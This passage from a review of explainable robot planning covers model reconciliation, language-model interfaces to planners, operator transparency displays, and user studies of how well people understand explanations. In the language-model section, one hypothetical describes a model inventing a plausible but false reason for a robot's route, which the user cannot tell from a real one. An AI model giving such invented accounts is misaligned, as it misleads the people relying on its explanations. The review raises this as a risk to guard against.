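In a second study, 27 people played the commander outside the building. For each of 12 maps, they decided whether the robot's plan was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Most of those who asked for an explanation answered correctly. Those whose corrections proved only that the plan would work usually recognised this, so they were not simply agreeing with the robot.

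But the robot's corrections were always true and every plan was workable, so we can't tell from the study whether people would notice a false correction. The study also had no group that judged the same plans without being able to ask for an explanation.

A robot can avoid the need to explain by doing what the person expects, but this can raise the cost of its plan. In the second study, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Plans that already looked best on the commander's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. People still asked for an explanation of these plans about a third of the time, perhaps because the scoring rewarded caution and the best route on a map is hard to spot.

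### What the robot has to know about the person

To correct a false belief, the robot needs to know or guess that the person holds it. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) learns from people's answers which corrections help, without writing down the person's beliefs. The researchers showed online participants the behaviour of a robot that handles boxes and used 38 people's answers to train a predictor. It predicted that telling people fragile boxes need inspection at a certain station would be enough to justify a detour there, because they would work out that the box was fragile. The predictor did well on answers held back from its training (a score of 0.935), but all the answers came from the same scenario. The researchers had also removed seven people who found nothing puzzling in the robot's behaviour.

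Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, use probabilities to represent the beliefs of the person receiving an explanation. In their example, an office robot delivers a parcel by the longer corridor B. Its supervisor thinks corridor A is probably clear and asks why the robot didn't go that way. The robot replies that corridor A is very likely crowded and that it would probably get stuck there. In the robot's model of the supervisor, this reply raises the supervisor's probability that the robot avoids corridor A from 0.4 to 0.7.

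To compare possible explanations, the researchers calculate an explanatory gain. If b is the behaviour, A the facts the robot adds and D the belief it asks the person to drop, the gain is

G = log₂[P(b | A) / P(b)] + log₂[P(A | not D) / P(A)]

The first term measures how much the new facts raise the probability of the behaviour. The second measures how much more believable those facts become once the person drops the old belief. In the corridor example, the second ratio is 1 to 0.15, and the total is about 3.5 (the paper prints 3.04, which doesn't match the probabilities it gives). Over three-quarters of that total comes from assuming that the supervisor drops the belief that corridor A is clear, which a supervisor who has just walked down it might not do.

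Vasileiou and colleagues tested the method on computer benchmarks, without human participants. They simulated a person's knowledge by deleting or damaging parts of the robot's. The software explained 28 of 37 planning problems within 500 seconds each with the mildest damage, and 24 with the most severe. The problems it solved took one to one and a half minutes on average. Vasileiou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people understood and preferred this kind of explanation, but no one has yet tested whether the probabilities make explanations more useful to people.

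They also assume that the robot's model is correct, and use that assumption to decide whose belief to change. In the earlier example of the cleared boxes, the robot would tell the person that the corridor was full of boxes, and a trusting person who hadn't been there that day might believe it. The 2017 paper does let the person object and have the robot's model changed instead. An operator who disagrees needs a way to do this, and the robot should state which fact it is relying on so that somebody can check it.

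### Language models as translators

Typing a question is easier than expressing it as a constraint. A language model can turn the user's sentence into a formal question, pass it to the planner, and put the planner's answer into words, so that the reasons come from the software that chose the plan.

A user could also show a language model only the robot's route and ask why the robot took it. The language model would probably give a fluent answer, such as that the robot was avoiding the lunchtime crowd, even if the planner's model contained nothing about lunchtime crowds. The user could not easily tell this invented reason from a real one.

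Translation can also fail. If a user asks why the robot takes the north corridor, thinking of the kitchen route as the alternative, a language model might assume they mean the south corridor. The planner's answer would then be correct but wouldn't address the user's question. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) reports finding no earlier work on how well language models' guesses about an unstated alternative match people's guesses. A model may also distort the answer, for instance by reporting 0.4 expected collisions as a 40% chance of a collision. Prewritten sentences avoid this mistake but can't adapt to a follow-up question.

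Metzger, who also worked on XRL-DINE, and two colleagues built Chat4XAI, an early chatbot for explaining the decisions of learned controllers. According to *Chat4XAI Explains Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions* (2023), a page from paluno, their software institute at the University of Duisburg-Essen, it used OpenAI's ChatGPT so that developers would not have to define every possible question and answer in advance. The researchers used a self-adaptive service to test the explanations for fidelity, meaning that an explanation matches how the controller actually decided, and stability, meaning that it stays much the same when someone asks again. A chatbot needs both, since it could give the same wrong reason every time. The researchers did not test people's understanding, and the language model they used is now several generations old.

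In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) used a language model only to translate between the user and separate software that works out the answers. Their system explains conflicts between wishes, such as taking the children to a match and cooking dinner on the same evening. If the plan includes the match and the user asks how to find time to cook, the language model classifies this as a "how" question about the wish to cook. The software works out that the match would have to go, and the language model puts that result into words. Before answering, the system also shows the user how it interpreted the question, which helps people catch a mistranslated question but not a mistranslated answer.

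The researchers justify this division of labour partly by arguing that language models can't reliably handle complex planning alone. That argument is now weak, and one of the papers they cite for it is titled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. A better reason is that if a planner chose the plan, an explanation has to come from that planner's model, however well a language model could have planned the evening itself.

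Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the users' questions by hand and found that the language model had correctly identified both the type of question and its subject in 91. In most of the other cases, it asked for an unnecessary clarification or tried to answer from the conversation so far when it should have used the conflict software. The second mistake is more worrying because the language model then supplies the reasons itself, although the researchers report that such failures typically just led the user to ask again. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. The 91% applies only to how the model interpreted questions, because the researchers did not measure whether the worded explanations were correct.

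### Does conversation improve understanding?

Fouilhé and colleagues compared their chat interface with a menu of fixed questions and ready-made answers. They gave 131 people 15 minutes to plan a parent's afternoon with 19 wishes and 224 minimal conflicts. Fulfilling each wish earned points, and the best possible plan scored 27. Both groups got explanations from the same conflict software, so the study mainly tests the effect of conversation.

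Two earlier experiments, which used preset questions and no language model, compared asking questions with reading a fixed explanation. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 97 people find out why a household robot was offline. Some received one explanation, based on the robot's assumptions about what they already knew, and the others could ask up to four questions. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) had people learn how a computer model predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. One group read a report with all the explanations, and the other saw the explanations one at a time by choosing questions.

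| Experiment | Performance with conversation or questions | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fouilhé and colleagues, 2026 | 20.8 points, against 20.5 with the menu (not significant) | Explanations significantly more helpful |
| Vasileiou and colleagues, 2023 | 2.60 of 4 answers right, against 0.30 | Satisfaction 3.57 of 5, against 2.94 |
| Mindlin and colleagues, 2024 | Better at predicting the model (p = 0.004) | No significant difference in self-rated understanding |

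The language model therefore made people more satisfied, but did not measurably improve their plans. Nobody separately tested whether they understood the conflicts better. People who asked the chat interface more questions tended to get better plans (a correlation of 0.33), but this may be because keen participants both asked more and tried harder. There was no such link among people who used the menu.

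People in a pilot study had struggled to think of questions, so the chat interface suggested some, and participants took about 62% of their questions from these suggestions. One popular suggestion asked whether they could add any other wish without giving up what they had. The system answered it by checking every remaining wish, which would take many separate questions with the menu. This may explain why the chat group asked half as many questions as the menu group (11.4 on average, against 22.8). Some of the chat group's higher ratings could also be due to this suggested question rather than to conversation.

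The large difference in the household robot experiment is less impressive than it looks. Each of the four test questions had four possible answers, so guessing would get one right on average. The group given a single explanation averaged 0.30, which suggests that the explanation gave them the wrong idea or left out facts they needed. In the other group, people who asked only one question averaged 1.18 right answers. Those who asked more averaged 3.02, perhaps simply because each question revealed another fact.

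Mindlin and colleagues made the fairer comparison, since both groups had access to the same explanations. Being able to choose questions improved people's predictions, even though they didn't feel they understood the model better. The people who understood it best had asked more often what would happen if one attribute changed, but the best and worst performers alike ranked those questions least useful. The researchers analysed only 107 of the 200 people they recruited, after removing those who were inattentive, too fast or didn't finish. Predicting incomes is also much simpler than planning a robot's route.

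## What to show an operator, and when

Unlike someone planning an afternoon, an operator supervising several vehicles may have only a few seconds to ask questions, and may not realise that there is anything to ask about. A transparency display therefore keeps the system's goals, reasoning, predictions or uncertainty on the screen without the operator having to ask. Reading it adds to the operator's work, so designers have to choose what to include and decide when an explanation is worth an interruption.

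### Three levels of information

Much of the research on these displays comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. The American military has a practical interest in them because a 2012 directive requires the controls of autonomous weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators.

An operator needs situation awareness of the system as well as of its surroundings. The model in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) therefore has three levels of information about the system, one for each part of situation awareness. The delivery robot examples in this table are invented.

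| Level | Operator's question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the system trying to do? | Taking a parcel to room 12 by the north corridor |
| 2 | Why is it doing that? | The south corridor is shorter but has boxes in it |
| 3 | What should I expect to happen? | Arrival in about ten minutes, with a bump on one trip in ten |

Uncertainty belongs to level 3 because no prediction is certain, but a system's information about the present can also be uncertain. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, point out that planning software often has to fill gaps in its information with assumptions. They argue that the display should show each assumption and how uncertain it is. In the example of the corridor that somebody has cleared of boxes, an operator who sees that the robot is relying on a week-old map can send someone to look.

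When a system balances several objectives, its reasons include trade-offs. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes a US military project called IMPACT, in which planning software proposes how unmanned vehicles should respond to suspicious activity near a base. Operators can't see how the software works out its options, but they can compare the options graphically by fuel consumption, time to target and other outcomes. These comparisons are similar to the ones Sukkerd and colleagues offered end users.

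### Choosing between two plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model with a simplified version of IMPACT. Each participant played the operator of six unmanned vehicles, two each in the air, on the ground and on the water. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered another as a backup, and the participant chose between them. Everyone did eight missions with level 1 information only, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels.

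In three of every eight missions, the recommendation was wrong because the software lacked outside information, such as an update to what the commander wanted. Someone who always followed the recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time without rejecting any bad recommendations, so the researchers counted correct acceptances and correct rejections separately.

Stowers and colleagues report that people accepted good recommendations and rejected bad ones significantly more often when they could see the software's reasoning than when they had only level 1 information. Both rates were highest when people had all three levels. If the extra information had merely made people more trusting, they would have accepted more of the bad recommendations too.

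Response time and workload did not increase. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which people made better decisions with more transparent systems but took longer and worked harder. Participants also found the software most usable with all three levels. They trusted its decisions more, but their trust in its ability to analyse information did not increase.

The software's mistakes were omissions, which are easy to spot when its reasons are displayed. For example, a commander who has just asked for a quiet approach can easily notice that the reasons include only speed. If the software had accounted for noise but given it too little weight, the reasons would include noise and could look sensible.

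Mistakes were also far more common than they would be in a system people relied on at work. Someone who gets a bad recommendation in three missions out of eight has good reason to read the display every time, but an operator who gets one a month may well stop reading it, given the vigilance experiments Bainbridge cites.

### Does showing uncertainty help?

Mercado and colleagues added uncertainty and predictions at the same time, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Stowers and colleagues describe a follow-up that tried to. All the displays showed the software's goals and reasoning. One also showed its predictions, and another showed both its predictions and its uncertainty.

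People made significantly more correct acceptances and correct rejections with the fullest display than with the one that showed only goals and reasoning. They also took longer to decide, though their workload did not rise significantly.

But these two displays differ in both predictions and uncertainty, so the result does not prove that the uncertainty information made the difference. Barnes and colleagues nevertheless say the experiment showed that this information improved performance, mainly by helping people reject bad recommendations. They may be right, since people did best with the display that included it.

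The journal article *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) probably reports the same experiment but describes the displays differently. It says the simplest display showed only a map with the vehicles and their proposed routes, another added reasoning, and the fullest added both reasoning and uncertainty. It reports that people using the more transparent displays made better decisions and calibrated their trust better, but again responded more slowly. Because the two accounts differ on what people saw, they are weak evidence for the effect of showing uncertainty on its own.

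In the follow-up, people rated the software as most usable when the display included predictions but not uncertainty, and as least usable when it included both. They trusted the software's analysis most when the display showed uncertainty, but trusted its suggestions most when it did not. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of such an interface, also found that showing uncertainty seemed to reduce usability, while performance rose. A designer who chose a display based on which one operators prefer might therefore remove information that helps them.

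Results were less favourable with the Autonomous Squad Member, a small robot designed to accompany infantry soldiers and adapt to their tactics. In one experiment that Barnes and colleagues summarise, people trusted the robot more when they could see its reasoning, but adding uncertainty did not increase their trust. In a later experiment, showing predictions improved trust and situation awareness, but adding uncertainty brought no further benefit. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, found no differences in workload or usability between displays for this robot. Barnes and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to find out where, and in what form, showing uncertainty helps.

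Another experiment separated the two kinds of information more cleanly. It varied how transparent automated advice was and, independently, whether the advice came with a note rating the automation's confidence as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. More transparent advice led to faster, more accurate decisions and a lower workload. The confidence note had no overall effect, although people used it. When the note gave the lower rating, they rejected more of both the bad and the good advice, took longer, and found the work harder.

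A note that marks advice as low-confidence can fail to help. Suppose the automation is right in 70 of 100 cases that it marks this way, and the note makes people reject an extra tenth of both the good and the bad advice. They then reject seven more correct recommendations and only three more wrong ones. The note would help only if following bad advice did more than about 2.3 times as much harm as ignoring good advice, or if people could tell which of the marked cases were wrong.

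For this reason, it is probably more useful to tell an operator what the system is unsure about than how sure it is. An operator can check "I cannot tell whether the far door is open", whereas "80% probable" doesn't identify anything to check and can be ambiguous, as the rain forecasts were. The displays in the follow-up showed uncertainty both graphically and in text, but Stowers and colleagues did not analyse which form was easier to use.

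### How much reasoning to show

Operators also have other work to do. In one series of army simulations, the operator supervised a convoy of a robotic ground vehicle, a drone and a crewed vehicle while watching for threats in every direction. Software suggested route changes when something unexpected happened. According to Barnes and colleagues, short written reasons made operators less likely to accept bad suggestions, but superfluous information worsened their performance. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examined the same issue as a cause of complacency, the tendency to accept what automation proposes without checking it.

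The right amount of information also depends on the person. Across the convoy studies, people's video game experience, spatial ability and confidence in controlling their attention affected how they worked with the software. Barnes and colleagues take this as a reason to fit training and displays to individuals.

Here too, the messages people prefer may not be the ones that help them most. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (Schwammberger and Klös, 2022) cites a study of semi-autonomous driving in which drivers preferred messages that gave a reason ("Obstacle ahead") to messages that described the action ("The car is braking"), but drove most safely when they got both.

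Most of these experiments asked people who weren't operators to play the part of one and make a decision. van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues instead asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that keeps ships from colliding or running aground (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*). A ship that turns to starboard may be avoiding a ferry, a shoal or both, and an experienced navigator can often guess which from the chart. Testing experienced navigators matters because a display that helps a novice may add little to what an expert already knows. Interpretation is also a closer measure of understanding than a choice between two plans, but it can't show whether the navigator would stop a bad manoeuvre in time.

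### What an explanation costs

Even a good explanation takes time to read, and the system may have to wait for the operator's answer. Li, Adepu and colleagues (2020), in *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop*, propose that a self-adaptive system should calculate whether an explanation is worth giving. They focus on operators who are "on the loop", meaning they supervise the system and step in when its decisions look questionable.

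Li and colleagues' framework describes an explanation by its content (what it tells the operator), its effect on the operator's decisions, and its cost, which includes delay. The framework also allows for the operator making a bad judgement. The system then uses probabilistic model checking to find out whether the explanation would raise the system's expected utility. This technique calculates probabilities and expected totals across everything that could happen in a model.

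In a simple case, let p₀ be the chance that the operator decides correctly without the explanation and p₁ the chance with it. Let L be the cost of a wrong decision and D the cost of the delay. The explanation is worth giving if

(p₁ − p₀) · L > D

Suppose an explanation raises the chance of a right decision from 0.6 to 0.8, and a wrong decision causes a loss of 100. The expected loss from mistakes falls from 40 to 20, so the explanation is worth giving if the delay causes a loss of 15, for a net gain of 5, but not if the delay causes a loss of 25. An explanation that confuses the operator makes a right decision less likely, so it isn't worth giving even if it takes no time.

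A fuller calculation would also include the option of not involving the operator. Suppose 95% of a system's plans are right, the penalty for stopping a right plan is 10, and the penalty for letting a wrong one through is 100. The next table uses the acceptance rates from the experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues as the operator's accuracy (68% of right plans and 56% of wrong ones without alternatives, 89% and 25% with them). Those participants were not supervising a running system, so the rates are only plausible inputs.

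| | Right plans stopped (share of all plans) | Wrong plans let through (share of all plans) | Expected cost per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | 0% | 5% | 5.0 |
| Operator without an explanation | 30.4% | 2.8% | 5.8 |
| Operator with an explanation | 10.5% | 1.3% | **2.3** |

Asking an operator without explaining anything is slightly worse than not asking, because the losses from unnecessary stops exceed the savings from catching bad plans. With an explanation, the operator more than halves the loss, and asking is worthwhile as long as the delay adds a loss of less than 2.7 per plan. If both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 100, though, the system should go ahead without asking, because its own mistakes would lead to an average loss of 5 per plan, compared with 11.7 for an operator with an explanation.

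The harm from a delay also depends on who else is waiting. An operator who needs 20 seconds for each request can answer three a minute. If every request comes with an explanation that takes 10 seconds to read, the operator can answer only two. When 2.5 requests arrive each minute, adding the explanations makes an operator who was keeping up fall steadily behind.

Waymo's agents may have been in this position during the San Francisco power cut. A display explaining a car's uncertainty about a dark signal would have helped only if it let agents answer faster. If it had slowed them down, as the fullest display did to people in the follow-up to Mercado's experiment, more cars would have waited at dark intersections. A calculation that treats each request separately would leave out this effect.

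### A website under attack and an industrial plant

The operator may also do work for the system. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) considers operators who contribute knowledge the system lacks or make physical changes it can't automate. An explanation is useful here if it helps the operator do that work better.

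*Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* (Garlan and Schmerl, 2020) uses the example of a news website that may come under a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers send so many requests that ordinary readers can't get through. The planning software treats an explanation as one of the tactics it can include in its response to the attack. Whether it includes one depends on the information the system has about the operator's capability and on the resources needed to generate the explanation. A website has no physical equipment to control, but the decision about whether to explain is the same.

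Whether to show an operator an explanation depends partly on how capable they are. Suppose a mistake counts as a loss of 100 and reading the explanation counts as a loss of 5. If the explanation raises an expert's chance of being right from 92% to 95%, it saves only 3 on average, so the expert should not have to read it. If it raises a less experienced operator's chance from 60% to 75%, it saves 15 and is worth reading. But a complete beginner might not understand the explanation at all, so the least capable operator doesn't necessarily benefit most.

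Adepu, Li and colleagues later applied the framework for operators on the loop to industrial control in *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems* (2022). Garlan and Schmerl, in their 2022 project report *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security*, describe the test system as realistic and self-adaptive. They expect an explanation to improve the operator's knowledge of the system, and so their ability to override it.

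The website and industrial studies appear to assume how operators behave instead of measuring it. They can show that a system can make the calculation and how the answer depends on the numbers, but they are not evidence that real operators would decide better with the explanations the system selected.

The decision to explain is sensitive to the assumed numbers. In the earlier illustration with a delay penalty of 15, the explanation is worth giving only if it raises the operator's chance of being right above 0.75. If the designer assumes 0.8 and the true figure is 0.7, the system will keep giving explanations that do more harm than good. Experiments such as Mercado's measure the inputs to this calculation, which are correct acceptances, correct rejections and response times. But the figures would have to come from the system's own operators, since results for uncertainty differed even between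 two military robots.

### Warning people in advance

Giving the operator some of the information before it is needed can reduce the delay. *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2021) extends the calculation to advance notices. An operator interrupted without warning may start a task before understanding the situation. A notice gives them a chance to turn their attention to the task and learn its context.

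In one example, a person and a robot deliver goods together. The robot might tell the person two minutes ahead that it will need help at a door, and why it is going that way. The calculation of whether to send a notice, and in what form, takes into account how well trained the person is, the state of the system and the chance that the person will ignore the notice.

Whether the robot should send a notice depends heavily on how likely the person is to ignore it. If a notice would be worth 20 to someone who reads it, but people read only half of such notices, it is worth 10 on average. If the harm from interrupting the person's work is 12, the robot would do better to wait. Sending too many notices could also make people less likely to read the next one, and a calculation about a single notice leaves out this effect.

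Notices of this kind would suit predictable events, such as arriving at a door. They help less with a sudden fault, because the system doesn't detect it early enough to give notice.

### Detecting that someone needs an explanation

An operator's question can prompt the system to weigh benefits against drawbacks, but the system could also do so when it notices that its behaviour is likely to puzzle someone. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) proposes a loop for this, based on the monitor, analyse, plan, execute loop of self-adaptive systems. Its steps are monitor, analyse, build and explain (MAB-EX). Engineers can add it to a system that doesn't adapt itself.

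The monitor step records sensor readings, the controller's commands, the person's actions and the explanations they have already received. It might also check the person's face for signs that an explanation satisfied them.

In the analyse step, the system checks whether something needs explaining. The clearest sign is a question, such as "Why are we leaving the highway?" Other signs are behaviour that differs from what the system has done before, irregular sensor readings, a sudden change in how the person uses the controls, or a series of contradictory commands. Schwammberger and Klös add that the need can depend on how rare the situation is and how much experience the person has with similar ones.

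In the build step, the software uses an explanation model, which links events to the system's reactions. For example, a car may leave the highway because of a traffic jam ahead, because it has reached its destination or because it needs fuel. The software compares these possible causes with the recorded data to find the real one. The explain step then adapts the result to the person, with technical details for an engineer and a plain sentence for a passenger.

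The paper's main example is a narrow stretch of road beside roadworks. Approaching cars register with a controller, which decides which of them may go through. When a driver has to stop although the road ahead looks clear, the software explains that other cars are coming from the opposite direction and that a priority vehicle has registered to pass. If the driver asks why that vehicle has priority, the software goes back through the recorded events and finds that the vehicle registered as an emergency vehicle.

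Blumreiter and colleagues sketch two kinds of explanation model. One is a tree drawn up by people who know the system. Its root is something a person can observe, such as the car stopping, and its branches are possible reasons, each with a condition the software can check and a ready-made sentence. More detailed reasons lie further down. The tree can explain only what its makers anticipated. Blumreiter and colleagues report that, in earlier work on underwater vehicles, explanations from such a tree gave operators a more accurate idea of what the vehicles were doing and why.

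The other kind is a model that the software can run, made up of short scenarios that specify how the system must react to events and why. Because the software can also run the model forward, it could answer questions about the future, such as when the driver will be able to pass.

Because either kind takes extra work to build, Schwammberger and Klös propose extracting the explanation model from a formal model that engineers have already used to specify the system and check that it is safe. The formal model attaches conditions to every action, which software can use to explain the action. In their example, a self-driving car may enter a crossing only if its path is clear and it has the highest priority. A car's priority rises the longer it waits.

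The result needs editing before anyone but an engineer can use it. The software hides details that the reader doesn't need, such as the values of internal variables. Somebody may also have to add a reason that is missing from the formal model. For example, the model may record that the car brakes to keep a variable below some constant, but not that the constant comes from a traffic rule. After this editing, a passenger in the crossing example could read that the car is waiting because another car has been waiting longer.

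Blumreiter and colleagues did not test their loop with people, and Schwammberger and Klös had not implemented their method when they described it. Neither paper specifies how to weigh the need for an explanation against its drawbacks in the analyse step, although the calculation by Li and colleagues would fit there.

Looking for unusual behaviour can also miss errors that have been present from the start. If the weight on intrusiveness has been wrong since the delivery robot was installed, the robot takes the same unsuitable routes every day and nothing in its records stands out. The loop would respond if somebody asked about a route, but it wouldn't alert the operator unprompted. It might still interrupt the operator whenever the robot made a harmless detour for the first time.

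A system can't explain new behaviour if its explanation model doesn't cover it. Blumreiter and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that makes an emergency manoeuvre because the weather suddenly turns extreme. A learning component can add the missing cause to the model afterwards, perhaps by asking an expert, and the car can then give the explanation late or keep it for the next time.

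## Testing whether people have understood

A passenger may misunderstand why their car swerved in an emergency, even if the car explains the manoeuvre a minute later. They probably won't notice their mistake, so asking them whether they understood isn't enough to show that they did. Researchers can instead set people a task that is hard to do without understanding, but every such task leaves some part of understanding untested.

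### Five kinds of test

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should judge an explanation by what people can do with it. They compare several tests for controllers that have learned their behaviour. Most of these tests would also work for a planner.

The simplest test asks people to predict the system's next action. Researchers can mark the answers just by running the system. But the action may be easy to guess. For example, someone may predict that a robot will keep driving straight down an empty corridor without knowing where it is going. Researchers also can't use this test to evaluate an explanation that names the next action, because the explanation gives away the answer.

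In a goal test, people pick the system's goal from a list. Researchers know the right answer because they have trained several versions of the system, each with a different goal. This tests whether people understand long-term behaviour, but it takes more preparation and works best for systems with a single goal. Everyone in a building may know that the delivery robot tries to save time, avoid collisions and respect privacy, without knowing how many minutes it would spend to avoid one private office. (The study with software engineers got closer to this by asking which objectives the controller was pursuing.)

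The experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues asked participants to judge whether a plan fit given preferences. This task is the closest to what an end user has to decide, but the experiment showed that people may judge correctly using only arithmetic.

Engineers more often need to find a fault than to predict what a system will do. In the tank game, some people noticed that the controller wrongly predicted it would hit friendly forts, an error that a prediction test could easily have missed. A fault test has to include systems that work properly, because otherwise someone who called every system faulty would get a perfect score. The result also depends on which fault is tested, since a wrong weight and an out-of-date map produce different signs.

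The easiest method is to ask people how well they understood, but someone who has misunderstood an explanation can't report that they have. Gyevnar and Towers accept that such ratings show what people prefer, but point out that the answers can depend on how the question is worded and who answers it. Preferences still matter, because people may ignore an explanation they find confusing.

### Guessing the goal of a Ms. Pacman player

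*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) used the goal test to compare four kinds of explanation. The researchers trained four controllers to play Ms. Pacman, an Atari game in which the player's character eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. Eating an energy pill briefly lets the character eat the ghosts. One controller learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible. They included the last goal because engineers also have to recognise behaviour that makes no sense to a person.

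The 100 participants, recruited online, saw scenes from the game. Each scene came with an explanation of one controller's behaviour, and participants chose which of the four goals that controller had. They answered four questions for each kind of explanation. The same scenes appeared with all four controllers, so participants could not work out the goal from the scene alone, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

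| Explanation | Right answers | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the controller in a similar scene from its training | 53.0% | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map of the parts of the screen that most influence it | 22.5% | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.23 |

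Confidence and understanding are averages on a scale from 1 to 5. The two confidence columns were calculated from the paper's counts of answers and do not appear in the paper.

Only the video clearly beat guessing for every goal, with accuracy ranging from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. The chart of expected rewards did well only for the controller that tried to lose a life, which people identified correctly 50.5% of the time. It was the only controller with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs. For the other three goals, people using the chart did little better than guessing.

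People who read the next action identified the controller whose goal was to survive 46.5% of the time, but partly because "survive" was their most common answer whatever the real goal (144 of 400 answers). With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people considered important for a given goal differed from those that influenced the neural network.

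Participants' confidence was poorly calibrated. As the table shows, it was almost the same for right and wrong answers, even for the video. Participants were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and 38% of those were right, compared with 31% of the rest. When they were very confident after reading the next action, they were right only 20.8% of the time.

Ratings were no better as a guide to which explanations helped. People rated their understanding of the next-action sentence almost as highly as that of the video, although the sentence barely helped them. The chart of rewards came second in accuracy but last in ratings of both understanding and ease.

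Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, and that the survey asked only four questions per explanation. They also note that it did not check whether people were still paying attention after the introductions, and that the controllers sometimes played badly even when judged by their own goals.

### From a video game to a building

These accuracy figures probably don't apply to a delivery robot. The participants weren't engineers, they couldn't ask questions, and none of the four explanations compared a plan with an alternative. A planner with an explicit model can also provide the expected number of minutes and collisions, which are easier to interpret than a chart of rewards.

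The game was easier in one respect, however, because its four goals were designed to produce visibly different behaviour. A delivery robot has the same three aims whatever its weights are. In an equivalent test, people would have to identify which of four sets of weights the robot is using, and two of these sets might produce the same route in most buildings. Even in the game, people often mistook the controller that ate dots for the one that ate pills and ghosts, because the strategies overlap.

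An earlier experiment by Huber and colleagues, which Towers and colleagues describe, came closer to a system with several objectives. Its controllers gave different weights to the same sources of reward, and people had to pick the two sources that a controller weighted most heavily. They also did poorly while feeling confident. The physical side of such systems remains untested, because losing a life in a game has no lasting consequences and nobody had to decide whether to stop the controller.

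The warning about ratings is more likely to generalize than the accuracy figures are, because researchers have found the same problem in quite different tasks.

### Satisfied but no wiser

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people learn at what age imaginary Americans should start claiming their Social Security pensions. After each practice case, a third saw a real reason, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another third saw what the researchers call placebic explanations, which sounded like reasons but added nothing, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The rest saw only the right answer.

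In a test without explanations, people missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years if they had previously seen real explanations, 3.05 years if they had seen empty ones, and 2.87 years if they had seen none. Real explanations were significantly better than empty ones, but the evidence that they were better than none was weaker (p = 0.07 for the error, p = 0.04 for the bonus people earned). The two groups that had seen explanations were equally satisfied with the software. A robot's message that it chose a route because the route was best would also be an empty explanation, and it might satisfy the user as much as a real one.

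People's understanding can also improve without their ratings showing it. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) studied groups of learning robots, each of which sees only its immediate surroundings. Such a group can complete its tasks in different orders, so the researchers' summaries show which robots do each task and which tasks must come before others, and leave the rest of the order open. With these summaries, 20 people answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly on average, compared with 3.1 when they had a separate flowchart for each robot.

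Their ratings barely differed, even though they had learned their scores before giving the ratings. Of the seven ratings, only the one for completeness was significantly better. If the ratings were independent, the chance of getting at least one such result by luck would be about 30%.

In a second study, 21 people read explanations that answered questions such as when two particular robots do a certain task. The new explanations led to better test scores and better ratings on all seven measures than those from a simpler method. Ratings and performance therefore sometimes agree, but researchers have to test performance to know whether they do.

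Taking a test can also correct people's opinion of how well they understand. In an experiment by Chromik and colleagues, which Shymanski and colleagues cite, people rated their own understanding lower after a test than before it. Asking for this rating both before and after a test would therefore be an easy way to measure how much people overestimate their understanding.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

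Most explanation methods have not been tested with people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) found user studies in only 55 of the 238 papers it counted as directly in the field (23%). An earlier survey, cited by Towers and colleagues, found them in 16 of 74 papers (22%). Some user studies collect only ratings, so even fewer papers can have tested what people understood.

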